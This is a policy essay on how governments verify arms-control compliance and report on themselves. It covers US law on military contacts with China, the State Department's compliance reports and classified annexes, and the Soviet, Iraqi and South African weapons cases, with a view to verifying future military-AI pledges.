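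That year, Chinese officers asked about new weapons, the U.S. Army's plans to transform itself and how Americans develop military doctrine. The Pentagon grouped the year's questions by theme, so a reader cannot tell which visit a question came from or how the hosts answered it.

Even with a full transcript, Smith and Rohrabacher could still have disagreed with the Pentagon about whether the visit was lawful. Congress banned contacts that involve "inappropriate exposure" to one of the 12 areas, but never defined the term or specified how much exposure is appropriate. Kan suggested that Congress or the Secretary might clarify which contacts would create the risk.

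The law also left the certification to the Secretary of Defense, who had the most to lose from reporting a violation. A violation consists of the Secretary authorizing a contact that the Secretary should have refused, so any Secretary who certifies one is admitting to personal wrongdoing. The certificate for 2000 was due while William Cohen, who had been Secretary all year, was still in office. A Secretary who had approved an improper visit would probably have thought it proper at the time and would still think so in December. A clean certificate is therefore likely whether or not a violation occurred. Kan pointed out that Congress could have given the job to an authority of its own or to an objective observer outside the department.

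### What the rule does achieve

Defenders of Section 1201 can reasonably say that it was meant to make officials careful and seems to have done so. In 2014 four Chinese ships joined RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise off Hawaii, at the U.S. Navy's invitation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese asked for training in boarding a ship from a helicopter against resistance, and the Navy refused. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) noted that a U.S. Air Force instruction issued that year both encouraged and limited its members' contacts with the Chinese military. The PLA has repeatedly complained that the law is an "obstacle" to better relations, which suggests that it denies China something it wants, although Beijing also uses such complaints as leverage.

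It is hard to tell whether the certificate deserves any of the credit. The Navy might have refused helicopter training without any law, and the Air Force based its instruction partly on classified directives, so outsiders cannot see how closely it follows Section 1201. In 2010 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Robert Willard, told a House committee that no current exchange came close to being prohibited by the law. Officials may have been keeping well clear of the limit, or they may have interpreted it so loosely that no exchange would reach it. The ban itself probably provides most of the deterrence, because staff have to consider it before each visit, while the certificate adds an annual reminder.

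The record-keeping argument is stronger. The Pentagon conceded in a memo that much of the information from before 1999 was scattered or missing. A yearly duty to report gives officials a reason to write down what happened while people still remember it. An investigator can use those notes later, even if the original report was vague or secret.

### What outside checks would add

An auditor would most directly address the problem of certifiers judging their own decisions. The Pentagon's inspector general could compare a visit's approved itinerary with the escorts' notes, interview the hosts and read secret files. But that office is inside the department, and the Secretary can legally block some of its inquiries into sensitive matters as long as Congress is told. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and is more independent. It set a precedent in this field in 1996,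 when it audited the defence conversion commission at the request of the House committee's chairman.

The missing definition would still limit auditors. The GAO could establish that Chinese officers had spent two hours in a simulation centre, but it would have no agreed test of whether that was too long. This would be a smaller problem than the present one, because legislators would be arguing about what a visit meant after auditors had established what happened.

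A fuller list of events would take much less work. The 2001 report already had the right form and needed a few more columns for the sites the visitors saw, what the hosts showed them, which of the 12 areas came up and who approved the visit. Readers could also check such a list for completeness more easily by comparing it with Chinese press coverage of the trips, and the Pentagon would need to explain any visit that was reported in Beijing but missing from its list.

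Kan also raised the possibility of binding reviews by counter-intelligence officials and the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that guards against harmful transfers of technology. Reviews before a visit could prevent harm that the Pentagon could otherwise only report afterwards in its certification.

A classified annex would let the committees read what the department will not publish, such as its intelligence on what Chinese visitors reported home. But the same department would write the annex, so the conflict of interest would remain. Secret annexes can also cause disputes, as the State Department's did in 2019.

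All these checks would concern American conduct, so even an audited certificate would be no evidence of China's. The reports on contacts record a little Chinese behaviour, mainly refusals. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest version of the merged report, issued under the Pentagon's new name, notes that the PLA rejected a meeting with the American defence secretary in November 2024. This may help readers judge how willing China is to talk, but it doesn't show how China uses AI in its weapons.

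### The certificate today, and contacts on AI

The ban is still in force, but the Pentagon no longer has to issue a separate certificate. In December 2011, *112th Congress Public Law 81* deleted the requirement to certify by 31 December and made the certification part of the annual report on China's military. The 2014 edition of Kan's study does not reflect this change and describes the proposal to remove the certificate as dropped. In the August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, Section 1201 contains only the ban, the 12 areas and the exceptions.

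It is less clear whether the Secretary must still include a certification in the annual report. Congress has amended the requirements for that report several times since 2011, and a House bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5180* (2025), proposed to modify and extend them again. The account of defence contacts in the 2025 report contains no certification. The Secretary could have given one elsewhere, such as in a classified version, or Congress could have dropped the requirement.

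The Pentagon has more contacts to certify than before. In the 2025 report, the department promised "a wider range" of communications with the PLA. The Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) records that its officials hosted a Chinese general in Washington that month for annual policy talks. In July 2026, Robson reported in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, had said communication between the two militaries was stronger than it had been in years. Congress may have to wait until late 2027 for details of the 2026 contacts if reports continue at the same pace, since the one published in December 2025 described contacts made in 2024.

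Section 1201 covers exchanges between the American armed forces and representatives of the PLA, so it does not seem to cover some of the new contacts, such as a July 2026 meeting between the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, and a Chinese vice foreign minister, or an AI dialogue led by the Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice-premier. The ban would apply if officers from both militaries joined the AI talks. AI is not named among the 12 areas, but "other advanced capabilities" would probably cover it, and a discussion of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons would touch on nuclear operations.

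The law could obstruct the checks that would make an AI pledge more credible. Suppose the two militaries agreed to let Chinese officers watch an American operator accept or reject a targeting system's recommendations. The Secretary would first have to decide that the exposure was not "inappropriate", a term the law does not define, and critics in Congress would be ready to call it a violation. Sharing decision logs would be harder still, because the release of classified or restricted information is one of the 12 areas. Congress could allow such checks by exempting verification visits that both governments had agreed to, as it already exempts humanitarian exercises.

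## The State Department's yearly compliance report and its classified annexes

Congress also requires a yearly report in which the State Department judges whether the United States and other countries have kept their arms control commitments. The President submits it to Congress as an unclassified text with classified annexes. Only the part on American conduct is self-reporting, since the rest assesses other countries. If the United States concluded that China had broken an AI pledge, this report would be the natural place for the finding.

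### Who writes the report

Section 2593a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the President to submit the report by 15 April. The Secretary of State prepares it and needs the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, but only has to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Until a reform took effect in 1999, a separate arms control agency wrote the report and only had to consult the head of intelligence. The director can now block a finding that goes beyond the agencies' evidence, but this safeguard is limited because the President appoints and can dismiss the director.

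The report must be unclassified, "with classified annexes, as appropriate". The department must identify every open question about another country's compliance with an agreement, in unclassified form "to the maximum extent practicable". It must also summarise in detail what the intelligence agencies know and conclude about possible breaches, "at least in classified annexes". Six congressional committees are therefore entitled to the intelligence, while the public sees what the department considers practicable to release.

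The latest public edition appears to be the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), issued in April 2025 and covering conduct in 2024. If the President misses the April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. Congress may have received either document in 2026 without the public seeing it, because the law requires the executive branch to submit them but not to publish them.

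### How officials reach a finding

Officials compare the exact wording of the obligation with what they know of the country's conduct from intelligence, agreed verification measures, open sources, diplomacy and anything the country itself has provided. A Chinese annual report on military AI would be one piece of evidence among several in this comparison.

They then choose a category based on how certain they are and whether the promise is legally binding. The examples below come from the 2025 edition.

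| | Legally binding agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The United States has determined that a breach occurred | **Violation** (or non-compliance): Iran failed to cooperate fully with nuclear inspectors | **Non-adherence**: Kyrgyzstan did not send other states the yearly data it had promised on its armed forces |
| The United States suspects a breach, but the facts or the law are uncertain | **Compliance concern**: Russia may have failed to give notice of nuclear tests | **Adherence concern**: China and Russia are secretive about their test sites, though both have pledged not to test |

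Some findings favour the country concerned. The department judged, for example, that Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024.

The easiest violations to detect are failures to submit required data or notices. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, a political agreement among European, North American and Central Asian states, each government sends the others data on its forces by 15 December, gives notice of major exercises and accepts inspections. The U.S. Department of State found that Kyrgyzstan had sent no data since 2014 and had not announced exercises in September 2024 that its own military alliance had described in press releases. Officials could establish both failures without secret intelligence. The Vienna Document provides for inspections even though it is not a treaty, so the United States and China could also add checks to an AI pledge without making it a treaty.

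### Where an AI pledge would fall

The 2025 edition's table of contents shows no chapter on AI, although Biden and Xi made their pledge about nuclear decisions in November 2024, within the year it covers. The law probably allows such a chapter, because in 1999 Congress widened the assessment of other countries from "agreements" to "agreements or commitments". An administration could still argue that an understanding between leaders about who makes nuclear decisions is not arms control.

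If officials did write a chapter judging China's "adherence", then without an agreed text of the Shenzhen understanding they could measure Chinese conduct only against Bessent's descriptions. The most they could defend is probably an adherence concern. A duty to file a yearly report would be easier to enforce. They could find non-adherence if China filed nothing, as they did with Kyrgyzstan, but they would need intelligence to contradict a false report filed on time.

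American law also protects political pledges less well than treaties. The compliance report must identify every open question in unclassified form and repeat each issue every year until officials resolve it, but both rules mention only "agreements". PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) reproduces a further requirement, which Congress created in 2014. The Defense Secretary must notify the President of any suspected serious foreign breach that the compliance report omits, but only if the breach concerns a treaty.

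Political commitments have already dropped out of the public text. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) covered China's missile commitments and the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, parallel pledges by Washington and Moscow in 1991 and 1992 to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons. Neither subject is in the contents of the 2025 report, and the department gave no reason there.

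### American conduct and everyone else's

The department reported in 2025 that the United States "continued to be in compliance with all of its obligations". It had reached the same conclusion about 2019, according to *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020). Review groups inside the Pentagon oversee the armed forces' compliance. When another country formally raises what the department calls a "legitimate" concern, officials review the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance", wording that leaves little room for finding a violation.

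The law also requires a list of the substantive questions that arose about American conduct during the year and of any corrective action. The report's public text contains no such list. There may have been no questions, or the list may be in an annex.

The United States says it has destroyed its declared chemical weapons. This claim is much stronger than the report's other claims about American compliance because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that implements the global ban, verified the destruction. For most other agreements, the department simply states that American activities were consistent with them. It even counts the American decision to withhold New START data and inspections as compliance, because it considers them lawful responses to Russian violations.

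The findings on other countries rest on satellites, intercepts, informants and international inspectors, so they can include information that the accused government would not have volunteered. But the State Department is still an interested party. When the 2020 edition came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the department for offering little evidence for its accusations.

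An AI pledge would widen the gap between the two halves. In 1999 Congress extended the report to political commitments, but only for other countries' conduct. The clause on American conduct still covers only "obligations" under "agreements". The department would therefore have to assess whether China kept humans involved in military decisions, but could leave out whether the United States did. It might include American conduct anyway, as it did in 2025 when it mentioned the voluntary American moratorium on nuclear tests. If it left American conduct out, Chinese readers would have reason to dismiss the report.

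### The 12-page edition of 2019

On 15 April 2019 the State Department sent Congress a 12-page unclassified report, down from 45 pages in the 2018 edition and 54 in the 2017 edition. A month later the Democratic chairmen of three House committees, Adam Smith, Adam Schiff and Eliot Engel, wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to object. *Smith, Schiff, and Engel Demand Briefing and Documents on Arms Control* (Office of Rep. Adam Smith, 2019) includes their full letter.

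Most specifically, they charged that the department had moved public material into the secret annex. American officials mark each paragraph of a classified document with its own classification level, and the chairmen said that dozens of paragraphs in the annex were marked "(U)", for unclassified. Many resembled passages in earlier public editions. The public text had no substantive discussion of Russia, a subject that had filled many pages in 2017 and 2018, even though Washington was preparing to leave the INF Treaty over a Russian violation.

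The chairmen also suspected a motive behind the edition. Reuters had reported that some officials thought it slanted the evidence on Iran and might help justify military action. The chairmen said much of the public text consisted of "hypotheticals or opinion". They asked for a briefing on how officials had drafted it, including the role of political appointees, and for supporting documents by 23 May.

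In a letter accompanying the report, Assistant Secretary of State Mary Elizabeth Taylor had explained that a "longer unclassified version" would follow once officials completed a declassification review of the lengthy annex. The chairmen replied that the law did not provide for several unclassified versions of different lengths, and that an executive order forbids officials to use classification to delay the release of information that needs no protection.

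The longer version came out on 22 August, more than four months after the deadline. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) describes it. The department now said that Russia had fielded several battalions of the banned 9M729 missile by the end of 2018, raised questions about Russian and Chinese nuclear testing, and said that Iran was not at that time carrying out the key activities needed to produce a nuclear device. The United States had formally left the INF Treaty 20 days earlier, so that year's fullest case against Russia came too late to inform the decision. The harm was limited because earlier editions had already made the main charge.

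The chairmen's charge about the paragraphs is convincing because they had read the annex and the department later published a longer text. Their suspicion about motive is harder to judge. Taylor had promised the August release, and reviewing paragraphs already marked unclassified can have a legitimate purpose, since harmless facts sometimes reveal a secret when put together. But the department had managed to publish 45 pages the year before. In 2020 it again released only a summary in April and delayed the full report, as Loftis (2020) noted in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*.

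### What an annex can and cannot do

The main benefit of an annex is that cleared readers can check the public report against it. In the 2019 dispute, only they could discover that the department had put unclassified paragraphs in the annex. Cleared legislators can also compare a public finding with the intelligence behind it and ask why the department called something a violation when the agencies were unsure. But they cannot collect their own evidence, and they depend on the executive branch's summary of what it knows.

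An annex also protects sources. Suppose the United States learned from a Chinese engineer that a drone unit had switched off the step requiring an operator to approve each attack. If the department published that detail, Chinese investigators could list the few people who knew it. The source might go to prison, and Washington would lose its means of detecting the next breach.

The drawback is that a classified annex cannot persuade third countries or the American public, because they cannot read it. China already knows what its drone unit did, but it will be deterred only if it believes the United States knows too. Diplomats can confront Beijing privately, but allies also have to believe the charge before they will join in a response.

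The classified annexes also make it hard to interpret a public report that lists no breach. In the 2025 edition, the department warned that some findings might appear only in the SECRET or TOP SECRET annexes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two readers start out 70% confident that China is keeping an AI pledge, that American intelligence would detect half of all breaches, and that the department would publish one in five of the detected breaches and put the rest in the annexes. A legislator who finds no breach in the public text or the annexes should become about 82% confident. Someone who can read only the public text should reach about 72%, because 90% of breaches would not appear in it.

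Officials can also use the classified annex to hide a weak finding from expert criticism or an unwelcome one from voters. Without changing the underlying assessment, an administration could leave an AI finding in the annex if it wanted good relations with Beijing, or publish it if it wanted a confrontation.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, 2019) argues that governments often want to expose other states' violations but hold back for fear of revealing how they found out. An international body can help if it can act on secret intelligence and keep it safe. The paper found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency improved its protection of such material, states shared more intelligence with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Sharing intelligence this way gives influence to the states that supply it. Military AI has no equivalent agency,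 so the United States would have to choose between reporting a suspected violation in a classified domestic annex and making a public accusation.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made such an accusation when he told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test ban treaty, which is not yet in force.

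The State Department's public compliance report of April 2025 did not mention the alleged secret Chinese nuclear tests. The department wrote that "for the unclassified Compliance Report" it had identified no new issues with the testing moratoria, though it remained concerned about Chinese secrecy. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* pointed out the omission and noted that it was unclear when officials had concluded that China was testing. The finding may have been in a classified annex for years, or analysts may have reached it after April 2025.

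Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw then released more detail, some of which he described as newly declassified, according to the Associated Press' *US reveals details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. He gave the time of the event and a seismic magnitude of 2.75. RFE/RL's *No 'Gentleman's Agreement' Between US, Russia On Expired Nuclear Treaty* quoted him as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion".

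Outsiders could now check part of the claim but could not settle it. The organisation that runs the treaty's global sensor network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said both were far below the roughly 500 tons of explosive yield that the network can reliably identify, so the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, said it could neither confirm nor refute a test.

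Their uncertainty leaves open the possibility that China tested. DiNanno alleged that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. According to an American scientific study that Liang cites, a cavity in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton explosion might look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. By August 2026, Yeaw was citing the suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. Carnegie and Carson had described this risk in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), arguing that exposing a violation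 can lead other states to break the rule themselves. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposed instead that Washington begin technical talks on voluntary measures to detect very small tests, according to the association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

An accusation about military AI would be harder to check because no worldwide sensor network records whether a person approved a drone strike. There would be no equivalent of Floyd or NORSAR with independent data.

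### How to make the public half more useful

Congress could specify what the public text must contain. The existing phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" did not prevent the 12-page edition. A firmer rule might require, for every agreement and political commitment, the category of the finding, the kind of conduct involved and the other government's reply. It should also cover American conduct under political commitments, which would take only a small change to the existing clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Congress can oversee non-binding commitments, so it could do this even for a pledge the Senate never voted on. The department could fairly object that even a bare finding may warn China that it has been caught, so the rule would need a narrow exception for sources in danger.

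It would be easier for the State Department to attach a confidence level to each finding, as American intelligence agencies already do when they describe their judgments as having high, moderate or low confidence, and to record whether any agency disagreed. Readers could then tell a near-certainty from a guess. In 1987, for instance, they would have learned that six agencies had split evenly over Soviet nuclear tests. The confidence level would still be the accuser's own opinion, but officials would find it harder to present a weak case as a strong one.

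Declassification reviews would help most if they followed a fixed timetable. Officials could complete the first review before 15 April, to avoid a repeat of the 2019 delay, and review the annex again after perhaps three years. At present an administration can release old intelligence when it suits its policy. DiNanno mentioned Trump's plan to resume testing just before accusing China, which made it easier for Beijing to call the accusation a pretext. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a scheduled release that way.

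The United States could also show the annex, or a version of it, to allied governments. Allies with their own satellites and informants might confirm a finding or dispute it, and their agreement would make a joint response more likely. But close allies often rely on the same American intelligence, in which case their agreement adds little independent evidence. China would probably discount the allies' agreement in either case.

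## False declarations: Soviet biological weapons and Iraq's nuclear programme

The State Department weighs a country's own declarations along with intelligence, and a government can mislead by leaving things out of its declarations. The Soviet Union and Iraq both did this while building weapons they had promised not to build. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled a small nuclear arsenal, and inspectors found the account true as far as they could establish. They could check it against uranium stocks and old factory records, whereas outsiders had no comparable evidence about the Soviet biological programme.

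### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The final text, negotiated by the United States and the Soviet Union, contained neither provision (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). At the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme.

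That programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, health and agriculture ran some of the facilities, and others belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to start production if the leadership expected a major war, so a visitor in peacetime might have found no weapons there. Together, these plants could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

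Since 1987, members of the convention have exchanged yearly forms called confidence-building measures. Submitting them is a political commitment, and nobody verifies their contents. At first governments reported on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, published research and scientific contacts. In 1991 they agreed to add their biodefence work, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union took part from the start without revealing its weapons programme, as it could truthfully list a laboratory and leave out its purpose.

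An anthrax outbreak had already aroused suspicion in April 1979, when it killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat through the 1980s. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some American scientists found the official story plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. After the Soviet collapse, the new government let in a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, which interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and animals had died farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern, so the findings proved, 15 years after the outbreak, that the anthrax had leaked from the facility.

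Defectors provided better and earlier information. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. The following March, Britain and the United States asked Moscow to end the programme. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. Soviet military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, so even an honest Soviet leader might have signed an inaccurate declaration.

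The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Until mid-1971, however, the FBI and the U.S. Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the programme was secretly continuing, which gave Moscow a reason to doubt a truthful declaration. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this disinformation did not cause the Soviet decision to cheat.

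### Why the trilateral visits failed

In early 1992, under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials in charge, but they kept their posts. After further defections, the United States and Britain said in September that the work was continuing. They pushed Russia into signing a Trilateral Statement that provided for visits to biological sites, including defence ministry sites.

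Russia, the United States and Britain exchanged visits to non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, but the visits to Russian military laboratories never happened. Russian negotiators wanted reciprocal access on terms that the other two governments would not accept, and the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators and Yeltsin, who lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. The 1992 Trilateral Statement was also a political document, with nobody appointed to judge compliance and no penalty for violations, so Russia had little to lose by delaying.

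Western governments made more progress by funding the conversion of Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work. These American and European programmes gave outsiders regular access to the facilities, which provided some assurance that the work there had become legitimate. But the defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

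### What the United States alleged in April 2025

The U.S. Department of State found in April 2025 that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the convention. The department says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and is modernising buildings that could support it, including a former military virology centre at Sergiyev Posad. Russia's yearly forms have consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research. Moscow denies having biological weapons or doing any illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

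The finding on China is weaker. The department raised concerns about Chinese military research on toxins and said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated an older weapons programme. It believes the programme ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production sites in Beijing and Lingbao. China has filed its form every year since 1989 but has never listed either site or disclosed an offensive programme, and it leaves out its research on marine toxins. China denies having had such a programme.

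The department published little of its evidence for either finding. If it is right about China, though, a perfect filing record is very weak evidence that the declarations are complete. Just over 110 of the convention's 186 members submitted forms in 2024, so a ranking of governments by how regularly they file would put China near the top. Many small countries file nothing, probably because they have few officials to spare and little to report, so a failure to file is not good evidence of concealment either.

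### Iraq before 1991

Iraq faced much stronger checks. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited regularly to measure it. They checked the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it where Iraq said it was. Some of the secret work took place at the same centre, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

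Governments had designed the system so that inspectors verified what a state declared and had no means to look for what it had left out. In a later article on Iraq, the IAEA called this a mistake by "the whole community". The agency did have the formal power to demand a "special inspection" outside the declared sites. But according to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, it used that power only twice in about 50 years, in minor cases in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, because such a demand can set off a diplomatic crisis.

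Kelley, an American weapons engineer, took part in the inspections of both Iraq and South Africa, so he is partly judging his own work. His account shows that the missing information often existed elsewhere. Western intelligence agencies had followed Iraq's purchases of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and European newspapers had reported on the purchases. The IAEA did not know that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was also producing yellowcake, a refined uranium ore, but the United States did, and bombed the plant in January 1991. Western agencies also lacked some information, and learned of a centrifuge site at al Furat only when Iraq inadvertently declared it.

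After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded a full declaration and gave inspectors access to any place, person or document. Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 mostly repeated what the International Atomic Energy Agency already knew. It listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the plant at Al Qaim. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it omitted two plants for enriching uranium with large electromagnets, at Al Tarmiya and Al Sharqat, and the sites for developing and producing the bomb itself. Iraq submitted this false declaration even though inspectors with almost unlimited powers were about to arrive.

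The inspectors found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material within weeks. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings that American intelligence had identified and found two progress reports on the weapons programme. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the documents. Iraq released another large batch of papers in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the programme, defected to Jordan. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting medics, housing and other logistical support.

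### What the Additional Protocol added

The discoveries in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

| | Safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, nuclear waste, and trade in specialised nuclear equipment |
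| Where inspectors go | Mainly agreed points in declared plants | Also other buildings on nuclear sites, usually at 24 hours' notice or less, and other places that raise questions |
| Environmental samples | Limited use | Inspectors can take samples at the places they visit |

The wider declarations give analysts more to compare. If one state reports exporting centrifuge parts and the buyer reports no enrichment work, the IAEA can ask about the discrepancy. An inspector can then visit the buyer's workshop and wipe its surfaces for samples. A laboratory can identify uranium in a few microscopic particles and measure its enrichment level, and such particles are hard to remove completely from a building.

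Sampling can also mislead. The IAEA wrongly accused Iraq of some activities because samples were contaminated while the agency was handling them, and it later introduced strict procedures to prevent this. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at an explosives test site and traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium. A positive sample is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate further.

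At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. The State Department's count for the same date, which includes nuclear-armed states such as the United States, is 142 states plus Euratom, the European atomic energy body.

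The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. A state with something to hide can decline to join, although its refusal may attract attention. A state can also stop applying it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 but stopped in February 2021, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions.

The protocol also does not guarantee that a declaration is complete. In 2012 the IAEA concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. Two years later Iraq reported that some kilograms of uranium compounds had been in Mosul. The agency's inspectors apparently had not known about them. The quantity was too small to be militarily significant, so this miss hardly mattered by Nitze's standard of effective verification.

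### Why inspectors believed South Africa

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October. The declaration included a large, previously unknown stock of highly enriched uranium. Outsiders correctly guessed that it came from a weapons programme, but the treaty did not require South Africa to explain the uranium's origin, and the government kept silent about the bombs.

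During this silence, inspectors acting on a tip asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a corrugated metal building there, which the hosts said the air force used as a store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and correctly found no evidence of nuclear testing, but they missed the site's purpose. South Africa had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for testing a bomb, although it never carried out a test at the site.

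On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and had dismantled them. He invited the IAEA to visit any site connected with the programme. The inspectors had to determine whether South Africa had destroyed the weapons and whether it had made more enriched uranium than it admitted, since an undeclared stock could have supplied another bomb.

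They first tried to answer the question about uranium with a balance. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and an enrichment plant divides it into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder, the tails. All the uranium-235 has to end up somewhere:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails + losses

In 1992 the two sides of the uranium balance did not match. The plant had measured its valuable product carefully but had never set up proper checks on its measurements of the tails, which it considered nearly worthless. Small errors in measuring the tails can throw the balance off considerably. For example, making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% leaves about 217 kg of tails if they still contain 0.3% uranium-235. If that percentage is wrong by just 0.02 points, the balance is off by 43 grams of uranium-235 for every kilogram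 of product. Over 600 kg of product the error reaches 26 kg, slightly more than the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

The inspectors therefore also estimated how much the plant could have produced. They examined thousands of operating records from its roughly 15-year lifetime, including those of shutdowns, equipment failures and, from 1980, electricity use. A secret production run would have needed machines and power at times when the records showed the plant idle or making something else. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared output. Closer study of the records had also reduced the gap in the uranium balance to within normal measurement error.

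South Africa could have forged the records, so the inspectors tested for that too. In an interview recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory, former inspectors recalled taking small samples of the documents to the FBI and agencies in other countries. Specialists there dated the paper and ink, and their results matched the dates on the records. The plant only had to keep its files for five years, and one inspector said they were lucky it had kept them longer. Its staff had written most of them for their own use, long before the government planned to show them to anyone. Faking a consistent set afterwards would have been very difficult.

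The evidence that the weapons had been destroyed was patchier. Auditors traced the enriched uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to the state arms company, Armscor, and back. Inspectors matched identification numbers on surviving parts with the weapons' logbooks, and in July 1993 they watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and concrete. But on 17 March the government had ordered the programme's documents destroyed, and it finished destroying them the day before de Klerk's announcement. Armscor had kept no record of how it dismantled the first device, and nobody had tracked the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme. South Africa also refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs.

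Kelley considers these limits reasonable, and they do not seem to have concealed anything important. South Africa wanted the world to believe it, let inspectors into every place they asked to see, and had records that outsiders could test. Investigating the weapons took only about 30 person-days in the field, although accounting for the uranium took hundreds. Even so, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use.

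### Laboratories, data centres and AI

South Africa was less open about its chemical and biological weapons than about its nuclear ones. During the 1980s it ran a secret programme for them, Project Coast, and no international body verified that the programme had ended. Much of what the public knows about it came from hearings of the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. The government's openness about its nuclear weapons was therefore a poor guide to how open it would be about other kinds.

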